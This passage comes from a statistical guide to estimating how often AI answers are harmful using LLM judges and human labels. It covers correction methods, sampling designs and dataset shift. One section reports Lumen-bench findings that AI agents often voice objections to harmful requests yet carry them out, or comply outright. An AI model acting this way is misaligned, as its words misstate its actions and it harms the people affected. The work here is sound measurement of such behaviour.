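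Correction can also make an estimate worse overall. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner, which found that the corrected prevalence can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, and correction reduces bias but increases variance. In the running example, the judge's raw rate is already correct when 9.1% of answers are harmful. Correcting it with 200 harmless and 20 harmful labelled items would add a standard error of about one percentage point. When harm is rare, the raw rate is so far off that even a poor correction usually improves it. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the raw rate is 0.99 percentage points too high, and a correction based on about 130 harmless labelled items would typically have a smaller error, though still one too large for measuring a rate of 0.1%.

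### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require r or f. It measures the judge's average error on a random labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average on all the traffic. If S is the judge's score or flag and Y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one,

estimate = (average S over all judged items) − (average of S − Y over the labelled items)

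The corrected estimate is right on average no matter how badly calibrated the judge is, because the judge's average error in a random sample is the same as in the population, apart from chance.

Suppose people label 10,000 random answers in the running example and find 10 harmful ones, while the judge flags 109. The judge overcounts by 99 in 10,000, or 0.99%. Subtracting that from the flagged share of 1.089% leaves about 0.1%. But the number of false flags in such a sample varies by chance, typically between about 80 and 120. Ten extra false flags would lower the estimate to about zero, and ten fewer would roughly double it.

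Labels alone would do better than plain PPI here, because the number of harmful answers in the sample varies much less than the number of false flags. For rare harms, plain PPI beats labels alone only if more than about half of the judge's flags are correct, and in this example 8% are.

*PPI++*, a later version of the method, reduces the judge's influence when its output is not very informative. It starts from the labels and makes an adjustment:

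estimate = (average Y over the labelled items) + λ × (average S over all judged items − average S over the labelled items)

If the judge happens to flag a smaller share of the labelled sample than of the rest of the traffic, the sample probably also has a lower rate of harm, so the adjustment raises the estimate. The number λ sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI.

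When the judge has scored far more items than people have labelled, the best λ is the covariance of S and Y divided by the variance of S. For a judge that only flags or passes items, this ratio equals its precision minus the share of unflagged items that are harmful. In the example, λ is about 0.083, so each surplus flag counts as about a twelfth of a harmful answer.

With the best λ, the variance is lower than with labels alone by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the true labels. For rare harms, that fraction is roughly the judge's sensitivity times its precision. The judge in the example therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 0.9 × 0.083, or about 7%. If its false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, its precision would be 90% and the reduction would be about 81%. As J approaches zero, so does λ. Fiedler notes that PPI++ then falls back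 on the labels, while the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes increasingly unstable.

### Averaging recalibrated scores

A *calibrated sum of scores* first turns each score into an estimated probability of harm and then averages the results. The analyst fits a calibration curve ĉ to the labelled sample and computes

estimate = (average ĉ(S) over all judged items) + (average of Y − ĉ(S) over the labelled items)

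The second part corrects any average error left by the fitted curve. After Platt scaling or isotonic regression, this correction is zero, so the estimate is the average recalibrated score. Wu and Resnick's simulations, described earlier, used a version of this method.

If the judge only flags or passes items, the calibration curve has two values. Using the 10,000 labels from the previous example, suppose that 9 of the 109 flagged answers and 1 of the 9,891 unflagged ones are harmful. The estimate is

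1.089% × 9/109 + 98.911% × 1/9,891 = 0.09% + 0.01% = 0.1%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for such judges this method and PPI++ with the best λ are equivalent in large samples. They also proved that no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance with the same random labels, and that the Rogan–Gladen correction has a higher variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect.

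A calibration curve has more room to improve on λ when the judge returns scores, because λ can only scale the scores linearly, while a curve can also fit a nonlinear relationship between scores and true values. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted items into three levels and varied how unevenly the true values rose from one level to the next. When the steps were even, all the corrected methods gave intervals of equal width. As the steps became more uneven, estimating a separate average for each level gave the narrowest intervals. The simpler methods remained valid but needed more labels for the same precision.

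### When labels alone do better

The next table compares the methods in the running example, assuming that people label a random sample and that the judge has scored enough traffic to make the sampling error in its average negligible.

| Method | 95% margin with 10,000 labels | Labels for a margin of 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.062 points | 15,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.22 points | 190,000 |
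| PPI | ±0.20 points | 150,000 |
| PPI++ or calibrated sum | ±0.060 points | 14,000 |

Lee and colleagues give a general condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats labels alone. With many labels and unlimited judging, it does so when

θ(1 − θ)(r − f)² > (1 − θ) f(1 − f) + θ r(1 − r)

For the judge in the example, this holds for harm rates between about 1.4% and 88%. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items must be right at least 85% of the time to beat labels alone at even one harm rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time beats them only at rates between 17% and 83%.

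Real judges often fail to meet this condition even when the rate is near 50%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another comparison set, so whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the judge. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they averaged 18 to 27 percentage points in width.

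Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, taking 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairings between Claude Opus 4 and another model. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The uncorrected intervals almost always contained the true win rate for one combination of judge and pairing, but never did for some others.

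PPI++ improves greatly on the other corrections, but it is doubtful that it improves much on labels alone here. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 50%, the usual formula for labels alone gives a 90% interval 24 to 26 percentage points wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their verdicts to add much information.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can remain valid on a new population with a different rate of harm. If people can label a random sample of that population, this advantage disappears, and PPI++ or a calibrated sum is the better choice.

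### Choosing which items to label

All the methods in the table start from a random sample, in which people read about 91 unflagged answers for each flagged one. The judge is more useful if it also guides the choice of items. In *stratified sampling*, the analyst divides the traffic into groups, has people label a random sample from each, and weights each group by its known share of the traffic:

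estimate = (flagged share × harmful share of labelled flagged items) + (unflagged share × harmful share of labelled unflagged items)

The flagged part of this sum is *confirmed harm*, which both the judge and people labeled harmful, and the unflagged part is missed harm. If people label 1,000 flagged answers in the running example, they will find about 83 harmful ones, so confirmed harm is 1.089% × 8.3%, or 0.09% of all answers. The 95% margin of error is about 0.02 percentage points. A random sample of all answers would need about 92,000 answers to include 1,000 flagged ones.

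False flags no longer distort the estimated rate much, because people read a sample of the flagged answers and discard the harmless ones. The analyst never has to estimate f. The judge's poor precision only means that people spend most of their time on harmless answers.

*Neyman allocation* divides a fixed number of labels among groups to minimise the variance of the estimate. Each group gets labels in proportion to its share of the traffic times the standard deviation of its labels. If a share q of the group is harmful, that standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). In the example, the product is 0.0030 for flagged answers and 0.0099 for unflagged ones, so about 23% of the labels should go to flagged answers, although these make up only 1.1% of the traffic.

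| How 15,000 labels are divided | Flagged | Unflagged | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 163 | 14,837 | ±0.051 points |
| Fixed number of flagged answers | 1,000 | 14,000 | ±0.025 points |
| Neyman allocation | 3,475 | 11,525 | ±0.021 points |

Moving fewer than a thousand labels to flagged answers halves the margin of error. Neyman allocation then reduces it only a little further, and it requires a guess at how much harm the judge misses.

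Stratified sampling is a special case of *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each labelled item gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the judge flagged 10,890 of a million answers, and people label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ones. Each labelled flagged answer represents about 11 answers, and each unflagged one represents 989. Adding up the weights of the answers labelled harmful gives an estimate of the total number of harmful answers. The chance of selection can also vary from item to item, for example by rising with the judge's score. Pinterest's system for sampling live content uses a version of this idea.

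The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labeling. If people label only flagged items, no weighting can recover the harm the judge missed. Large weights also make the estimate vary more from sample to sample. In this example, finding one harmful answer among the 1,000 unflagged ones raises the estimated harm rate by 0.099 percentage points, roughly doubling it. This happens in about one sample in ten. In the rest, people find no harmful answers among the unflagged ones, and the estimate is close to 0.09%.

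When such finds are rare, ordinary confidence intervals can fail. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which presents a method for using a model's predictions to choose which items to label, reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events, meaning that the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. The Neyman formula has the same weakness. In the running example, it implies that about 2,600 labels are enough for a margin of 0.05 points. About 2,000 of those would go to unflagged answers, and in four samples out of five, none of these answers would be harmful. The standard error computed from such a sample would be zero for missed harm.

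### The rule of three

A random sample of unflagged answers can contain no harmful ones even when some unflagged answers are harmful. If a share q of them is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The *rule of three* therefore gives 3/n as the upper 95% limit on q when the sample contains no harmful answers. The limit of 2.3/n used earlier for false flags comes from the same calculation with 10% in place of 5%.

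The table combines this limit with the result from 1,000 labelled flagged answers, which put confirmed harm between 0.07% and 0.11%.

| Unflagged answers labelled, none harmful | Missed harm at most | Total harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.07% to 0.41% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.07% to 0.21% |
| 14,000 | 0.02% | 0.07% to 0.13% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.07% to 0.12% |

With 4,000 labels in total, an analyst could report that the true rate is between 0.07% and 0.21%. That range is wide, but the judge's raw figure of 1.09% is far above it. Reporting confirmed and missed harm separately is more informative than giving a single interval, because the figure for confirmed harm is a measurement, while the figure for missed harm is mostly a limit on what people could have overlooked.

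For very rare harms, ruling out missed harm takes many human labels. One person could spend an afternoon checking the roughly 26 ChatGPT answers that OpenAI's judge flagged for self-harm, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. But to show that the judge missed no more than another 3.7 per 100,000, people would have to check about 81,000 unflagged answers and find no self-harm in any of them.

Judge scores can reduce the amount of labelling needed if missed harm is concentrated just below the threshold. Suppose that, in the running example, the 2% of answers scoring just below the threshold contain 80% of the missed harm. About one in 250 of those answers is harmful, so labelling 2,000 of them would reveal about eight, enough to estimate that part of the missed harm to within about 0.006 percentage points. The remaining 97% of the traffic still needs its own random sample, because the judge may give very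 low scores to some kinds of harm, and people would only discover this by reading low-scoring answers.

When annotators wrongly label an answer harmful, the error distorts the corrected rate most if the judge hadn't flagged that answer, because it then counts as missed harm and carries a large weight. Experts should therefore reread every unflagged answer that annotators label harmful.

### Two misses in Lumen-bench

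*Lumen-bench* gives a real example of reweighting. Bonás and colleagues wanted to know how often AI agents refuse or object to a harmful request in words but carry it out anyway, which they call the say-do gap. Their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorted 16,822 cases in which a model had used a tool with meaningful inputs. It labeled 8.57% of them as say-do gap cases and 86.19% as "comply", meaning the agent did the harmful thing without objecting. It labeled the rest as defensive actions, such as reporting the request, or as ambiguous.

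The 83 cases that one author labelled came from separate samples of each of the judge's categories. The author agreed with the judge on 14 of 21 say-do cases and also found two such cases among 24 that the judge had called "comply". There were none in the other two categories. Simply counting the author's labels would give 16 of 83, or 19%, but that figure reflects how the sample was drawn. Weighting each category by its share of all cases gives

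8.57% × 14/21 + 86.19% × 2/24 = 5.7% + 7.2% = 12.9%

The two cases the judge missed account for more than half of the corrected rate. Each adds 3.6 points, because each of the 24 labelled "comply" cases stands for about 600 others. If the sample had contained none, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with four it would have been 20%.

Bonás and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 4.89% to 24.08% by *bootstrapping*. They redrew the labelled cases at random, with replacement, 5,000 times and recalculated the estimate each time. In about 12% of such redraws, neither of the two misses appears. The interval includes the judge's original 8.57%, so the labels don't show that the judge's rate was too low. The interval doesn't account for any differences in the judge's accuracy between languages.

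The share of cases with any harmful action changed in the opposite direction. It fell from 94.76% by the judge's count to 82.53% after reweighting. The judge's figure is outside the reweighted estimate's interval of 69.39% to 92.90%.

Dividing the same 83 labels differently would have given a more precise say-do rate. The sample was spread fairly evenly over the judge's categories, which helps in checking each one. Given the shares the author found, Neyman allocation would have put about 71 labels in "comply" instead of 24 and reduced the margin of error from about 10 points to about 6.

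## Applying a correction to a new population

The corrections in the previous section need human labels from the population that the rate describes. Companies and researchers often don't have them. They label one dataset, measure the judge on it, and use the result to correct rates for next month's traffic, a new model or another platform, where they have only the judge's scores. This works only if what they measured also holds for the new data.

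### Two things that can stay fixed

Under *label shift*, harm becomes more or less common, but harmful and harmless items each keep the same distribution of scores. If the judge only flags or passes items, its sensitivity r and false positive rate f don't change, so the analyst can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old r and f.

With a *stable calibration curve*, the share of harmful items at each score is the same in the new population as in the old one, although the number of items with that score may change. For a judge that only flags or passes items, its precision and the share of harmful items among those it passes both stay the same. The analyst can then use the old curve to convert each new score into a probability of harm, and average those probabilities to estimate the new population's harm rate.

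Unless the judge is perfect, these assumptions can't both be true when the harm rate changes. Suppose people labelled a large sample in January, when 1% of answers were harmful. The judge had an r of 90% and an f of 1%, so it flagged 1.89% of answers. Of the flagged answers, 47.6% were harmful, and of the rest, 0.10% were. In later months the analyst has no labels, only the flagged share.

| Flagged share | Harm rate if r and f are unchanged | Harm rate if the calibration curve is unchanged |
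|---|---|---|
| 2.78% | 2.00% | 1.42% |
| 1.89% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1.45% | 0.50% | 0.79% |
| 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.58% |

If the flagged share falls to 1%, one assumption implies that harm has disappeared, and the other implies that more than half of it remains. Judging more answers wouldn't show which assumption is right, because both estimates are already calculated as if the flagged share were exact.

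### What a score means at a different harm rate

Calibrated scores become miscalibrated when the harm rate changes, but under label shift Bayes' theorem gives the exact adjustment. If π is the harm rate in the labelled dataset, θ is the harm rate in the new one, and s is a calibrated score, then

new score = (s × θ/π) / (s × θ/π + (1 − s) × (1 − θ)/(1 − π))

Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a dataset in which half the items are harmful, and 1% of items in the new population are. The new score is

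(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.98) = 0.018 / 0.216 = 8.3%

Counting gives the same result. The labelled dataset had nine harmful items with this score for each harmless one. In the new population, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the ratio of harmful to harmless items with this score falls from 9 to 9/99, or 1 to 11. This means 1 in 12 items with this score, or 8.3%, is harmful.

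In log-odds, the formula adds the same number to every score, in this example ln(1/99), or about −4.6. This has the same effect as changing the parameter b in Platt scaling, so an analyst who knows the new harm rate can update a Platt map without any new labels. But the new harm rate is usually what the analyst wants to find out.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also fails when the harm rate changes, because the judge's average error depends on that rate. On a balanced benchmark, the judge in the example flags 45.5% of items, 4.5 percentage points below the true 50%. PPI with the benchmark's labels would therefore add 4.5 points to the flagged share of any new dataset. In traffic where 0.1% of answers are harmful, the judge would flag 1.09%, and PPI would estimate a harm rate of 5.6%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would give 0.1%.

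This is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it has this advantage only if r and f are the same in the new population as on the benchmark. If the judge wrongly flags a larger share of harmless answers in the new population, the Rogan–Gladen estimate will be wrong too.

### Why covariate shift can move the calibration curve

*Covariate shift* is a change in which items occur, while the chance that a given item is harmful stays the same. For example, users might post more violent fiction this month, while the rules and the people applying them stay the same. The calibration curve can still change, because a judge can give the same score to items that differ in how likely they are to be harmful, and the mix of those items can change.

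Suppose a judge scores both violent stories and veiled threats 0.6, and 10% of these stories and 90% of these threats are harmful. If the labelled dataset contains equal numbers of each, half of the items scored 0.6 are harmful. If stories make up 80% of such items in the new dataset, the share is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%

The old curve would put the amount of harm at this score at nearly twice its true level, even though stories and threats are each as likely to be harmful as before.

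*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proved that the curve is guaranteed to stay the same under covariate shift only if the score is *sufficient*, meaning that it captures everything about an item that affects its chance of being harmful. Few judges are likely to meet this condition, because the score reduces a whole conversation to a single number.

Turning scores into flags makes the problem worse. In an example by Tasche, 30% of items are positive, and each item has a single measurement, which averages 1.5 for positive items and 0 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In the new population the average measurement is 2.5, but an item with a given measurement is as likely to be positive as before. The true rate is now about 76%, and averaging the probabilities over all the measurements gives exactly that rate. An analyst who instead splits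 the items at a threshold and uses the old share of positives on each side gets at most about 65%, whatever the threshold. The items above the threshold are now further above it than before, so more of them are positive than the old share suggests. Anyone who relies on a stable curve should therefore keep the scores rather than reduce them to flags.

Label shift doesn't have this weakness. If harm becomes more common but the harmful items are of the same kinds as before, any judge will give them the same distribution of scores, so at any given threshold it will flag the same share of them as before.

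Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking whether the label causes the data or the reverse. A disease causes symptoms, so if more people fall ill, the sick should have the same symptoms as before, which fits label shift. The words in a post cause readers to find it toxic, which fits covariate shift. If the score also captures enough about the words, the curve should be stable too. By this reasoning, whether an answer breaks a written policy is closer to the toxicity case, because the label depends on the text, while whether an attacker has hijacked an AI agent is closer to the disease case, because the hijacking causes the text.

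This reasoning is only a rough guide because both kinds of shift can happen together. People may also change their minds about what counts as harmful, a *concept shift* that can break both assumptions. Comparing two models with the same judge requires a similar choice. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) treats such a comparison as label shift and notes that this is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

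### Estimating the new rate with the EM method

Under label shift, the judge's scores on the new population are enough to estimate its harm rate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) does this with a general technique called expectation–maximisation (EM). The first guess is the harm rate in the labelled dataset. EM uses the formula above to adjust every score to that guess, then takes the average of the adjusted scores as the next guess. It repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

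Suppose a judge gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, which are calibrated on a dataset where half the items are harmful. In the new population, 18% of items score 0.9 and 82% score 0.1. The first guess is 50%, which leaves the scores unchanged, and their average is

0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 24.4%

With a guess of 24.4%, the two scores become 0.744 and 0.035, and the average score is 16.2%. Repeating the step gives 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, and the guesses settle at 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the same answer. This judge has an r of 90% and an f of 10%, so the corrected rate is (18% − 10%) / 80% = 10%. An analyst who trusted the old calibration curve would report the first average, 24.4%.

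EM never gives a negative rate. If fewer than 10% of the new items scored 0.9, the guesses would shrink toward zero, so EM has the same upward bias as clipping when harm is very rare.

The method also depends on good calibration. If the judge were overconfident and gave the same items scores of 0.99 and 0.01, EM would treat the high scores as almost always right and converge to an estimate of 17%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that EM finds the true rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated. It adds that the original paper also required the classifier's probabilities to be reasonably accurate, a condition that later papers rarely mention.

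Analysts therefore usually recalibrate the scores before running EM, and the choice of calibration map affects EM's accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling left a systematic bias. On a set of images, the average predictions didn't match the true class shares, even without any shift. With maps that also correct this bias, as the parameter b does in Platt scaling, EM was more accurate than competing methods.

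Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. They compared it with the confusion-matrix method, which for two classes is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True rate | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
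| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

EM was more accurate at every rate in the table, but both methods' estimates erred toward 50%, the rate in the training data. At a true rate of 10%, the lowest tested, EM's estimate was almost 1.5 times the true rate. These results are weak evidence of how either method would perform at rates of 0.1% or less.

Saerens and colleagues also proposed a test of whether the rate has changed. It compares how likely the new data are under the old rate and under the EM estimate. The test detected a change in all ten runs at every true rate other than 50%, and in none of the runs at 50%. However, it assumes label shift. If harmless items started getting higher scores, the test could indicate a change in the harm rate when there was none.

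### The mixture model and median sweep

The *mixture model*, which Forman tested in 2005, uses the whole distribution of scores and doesn't need them to be probabilities. The analyst records the score distributions of harmful and harmless items separately in the labelled dataset. The distribution in the new population should be a mixture of the two, so the analyst looks for the proportions that best reproduce it.

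| Score | Harmful items | Harmless items | New population |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Middle | 20% | 15% | 15.5% |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 73% |

In this example, a mixture of 10% harmful and 90% harmless items reproduces the last column exactly. For the high scores, 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 5% = 11.5%. Real data never fit exactly, so the analyst needs a distance measure to find the mixture whose score distribution is closest to the observed one. Forman tried every harm rate from 0% to 100% in steps of half a percentage point. For a harm rate near 0.1%, the steps would have to be much finer.

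The mixture model's fit can show that the label shift assumption is false. If 30% of the new items had middle scores, no mixture could match that share, because only 20% of harmful items and 15% of harmless ones have such scores. If the judge only flags or passes items, this check can't detect a false assumption when the flagged share is between f and r, because some mixture will always match it. Even with full scores, a good fit doesn't prove that the assumption is true.

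Forman found the mixture model surprisingly accurate with few positive training items. With 10 positive training items and a true rate of 20%, its estimates stayed close to 20%, while the estimates from classify-and-count and adjusted classify-and-count were much too low. This matters for harms so rare that people have found only a few examples.

*Median sweep*, another of Forman's methods, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction at many thresholds and takes the median of the results. If three thresholds give corrected rates of 8%, 11% and 30%, the median is 11%, so the outlier has little effect. Such outliers can easily occur at thresholds where r − f is small, because the correction divides by that difference.

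Wu and Resnick note that median sweep lacks a theoretical justification, although it worked well on some datasets. Kloos (2023) developed a successor, Continuous Sweep, whose bias and variance can be derived mathematically. Continuous Sweep outperformed median sweep in three simulation studies, but the two performed similarly on a real dataset.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests that favour them. Researchers usually take a labelled dataset and remove positive or negative items at random until the test set has the desired rate. This creates pure label shift, because the remaining items of each class are a random sample of the original ones. Forman tested his methods under this kind of shift, and Saerens and colleagues did the same with theirs. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) also simulated other kinds of shift. Many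 methods that had worked well under label shift did worse under these, and none worked well under every kind.

### What happens under the wrong assumption

Wu and Resnick measured the resulting error by extending the simulation described earlier, in which they knew every true label. For each of their four labelled datasets, they generated a new one with a different score distribution and estimated its share of positive items without using its labels. In two cases, the positive and negative items each kept their score distributions while the share of positive items rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, the calibration curve stayed fixed while high scores became more common.

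| Simulated classifier | True new rate | Mixture model | Old calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, score distributions fixed | 60.00% | 60.21% | 52.63% |
| Weak, score distributions fixed | 60.00% | 60.51% | 23.91% |
| Strong, curve fixed | 59.72% | 63.11% | 58.16% |
| Weak, curve fixed | 33.38% | 97.97% | 33.32% |

Even the weak classifier gave estimates within about half a percentage point of the truth when the assumption was right, but its estimates were useless when the assumption was wrong. In the second row, the true rate tripled, but the estimate from the old curve rose by only about four points. In the last row, the true rate had barely changed from 31%, but the mixture model attributed all the new high scores to positive items. Under the wrong assumption, the strong classifier was off by only three to seven points.

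The confidence intervals did not reveal the error. The 95% interval for the 23.91% estimate ran from 22.57% to 25.72%, far below the true 60%. The interval accounted for the random choice of labelled items but not for the possibility that the curve had changed.

Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, explains why the old curve underestimates change. If label shift is true, then

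old-curve estimate = old rate + R² × (new rate − old rate)

R² is the variance of the calibrated scores divided by π(1 − π), where π is the old rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For a judge that only flags or passes items, it equals the squared correlation between flags and true labels. In the January example, R² is 0.42, so when the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the old curve gives an estimate of 1.42%.

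For rare harms, even an accurate judge has a low R², because most of its flags are false. The judge with an r of 90% and an f of 1% has an R² of 0.07 when 0.1% of answers are harmful. The next table shows two ways such traffic could change after the labelling.

| Change | True rate | Flagged share | Rogan–Gladen with old r and f | Old calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm doubles | 0.20% | 1.18% | 0.20% | 0.107% |
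| f rises from 1% to 1.1% | 0.10% | 1.19% | 0.21% | 0.108% |

The flagged shares are almost the same, so no method that uses only the flags can distinguish the two changes. In both cases, the Rogan–Gladen estimate doubles while the estimate from the old curve barely changes. A company that uses the old curve to monitor a rare harm will therefore get stable estimates even if the harm becomes more or less common.

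Full scores contain more information than flags, but they don't remove the problem. Tasche shows that unlabelled data alone generally isn't enough to choose between a fixed curve and an assumption close to label shift, because both can match the new scores exactly. When causes are unclear, Tasche suggests computing both estimates to see the possible range, which can be wide. In Tasche's invented mortgage portfolio, where the riskiest loans rise from 10.3% to 13.3% of the total, the forecast loss rate is 2.8% with a fixed curve and about 7% under the other assumption.

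### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then applied both assumptions to real data. They used the Perspective API as the judge to estimate what share of comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. For each story, they took the same number of comments from every platform, so that a platform wouldn't appear more toxic just because controversial stories attracted more comments there.

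All the human labels were from August 2021. Five crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,150 comments per platform, and the majority decided whether the comment was toxic. Perspective's scores were too high on all three platforms, and fewer than half of the comments scored 0.5 were toxic. The calibration curves also differed between platforms. A comment scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two.

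Overall, Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. But for late 2022, their estimate was higher for Twitter/X than for Reddit when they assumed that the calibration curves had stayed fixed, and lower when they assumed that the score distributions had stayed fixed. The two sets of estimates differed by much more than the sampling error.

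In May 2022 Perspective changed and began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick detected the change and fitted new curves by comparing the new version's scores with the 2021 human labels. Those labels were still usable because they describe the comments, not the judge. Anyone who depends on a commercial judge can do the same if they notice the change and have kept the text of the labelled items.

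Even after this recalibration, the mixture model's estimates fell sharply when the new version arrived. The estimates from the calibration curves rose only slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell only slightly on Twitter/X. Toxicity is unlikely to have changed suddenly that month, so Wu and Resnick regard the curves' stability as a reason to prefer them for this task.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the curve method tends to give steady estimates whether or not toxicity changes. Both versions' curves came from the same labels, so both pull the estimates toward the toxicity rate of August 2021. If toxicity had doubled since then, the two versions' curve estimates could still have agreed and been far too low.

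The same objection applies to Wu and Resnick's recommendation to run two independent judges and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree. Suppose harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the two judges have R² values of 0.07 and 0.10. Their old calibration curves would give estimates of 0.107% and 0.110%, which are close to each other but miss nearly all of the increase. Agreement between two curve estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though large disagreement under an assumption is still a useful warning.

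### Recalibration maps on new tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested how well recalibration works across tasks. They used 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and answering questions about a text. The judges scored how likely an answer was to be correct, not how likely it was to be harmful. In each of 1,176 transfers, the researchers fitted maps to a judge's scores on one task and applied them to its scores on another.

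Afrin and Shihab use the term "harm rate" for the share of transfers in which the judge's Brier score on the new task was worse with a map than without one. The term doesn't refer to harmful content, so the table calls it "transfers made worse". The figures cover the main group of 448 transfers, which involved eight small judges with an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction.

| Correction | Labels from the new task | Transfers made worse | Average change in Brier score |
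|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | 0 | 34% | −0.052 |
| The same Platt map, then EM | 0 | 49% | +0.023 |
| Temperature scaling from another task | 0 | 13% | −0.147 |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | 12% | −0.136 |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | 9% | −0.171 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that the share of transfers made worse was 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task and 34% for the transferred Platt map. But these corrections differ in both their labels and their type of map. For Platt scaling, new labels reduced the share from 34% to 12%. For temperature scaling, they reduced it only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty in those two figures is much larger than the difference. New labels probably help Platt scaling more because a Platt map also learns how common correct answers were on the old task, which can be badly wrong for the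 new one. Temperature scaling mostly reduces overconfidence, which these judges showed on many tasks.

Platt maps transferred from one task to another worsened scores more for better judges. With four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the scores got worse in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, transferred maps worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, while a Platt map fitted to 16 new labels improved it by the same amount. The stronger judges' raw scores were more accurate, so a map from the wrong task could reduce their accuracy more.

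EM was the only correction that made the average worse. But it improved the scores in a control experiment where Afrin and Shihab created pure label shift, so they conclude that the differences between real tasks aren't label shift. EM also had only 16 unlabelled scores on each new task, which would have made its estimates unreliable in any case.

Afrin and Shihab also tried *importance weighting*, the standard remedy for covariate shift. It uses each labelled item's text, not only its score, to give more weight to items that resemble the new population. In the earlier example, it would give the violent stories more weight when they became more common. Afrin and Shihab proved that if the change is a covariate shift and the labelled data include every kind of item in the new data, exact weights give the correct average loss on the new data. In a simulation that met these conditions, estimated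 weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the exact weights did.

Weighting made no difference on the real tasks. Their texts differed so much that a simple classifier could typically tell two tasks apart perfectly, which left no similar items to give more weight to. The same could happen if a company labelled ordinary chats and then used those labels to estimate a rate for coding agents.

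These results are limited evidence about harm rates. Each transfer had only 24 test items, so individual results are noisy and only the averages mean much. Correct and incorrect answers were also both far more common in these tasks than harmful answers are in ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 16 contains none 98% of the time, and a map fitted to such a sample has no data on how harmful answers score. A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee a more accurate total, because temperature scaling can greatly inflate the sum of scores when harm is rare.

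### What a few new labels can settle

Afrin and Shihab proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new dataset without either labels from it or an assumption about how it relates to the old one. Suppose every item in the new dataset looks the same and gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the items are harmful. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same probability in both. A probability of 50% is off by 25 points in each case, and any other probability is further off in one of them.

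Wu and Resnick therefore suggest labelling a second sample, from one of the new datasets, to see which property stayed fixed. For example, an analyst who finds that the curve stayed the same from August to January has some reason to rely on it in February.

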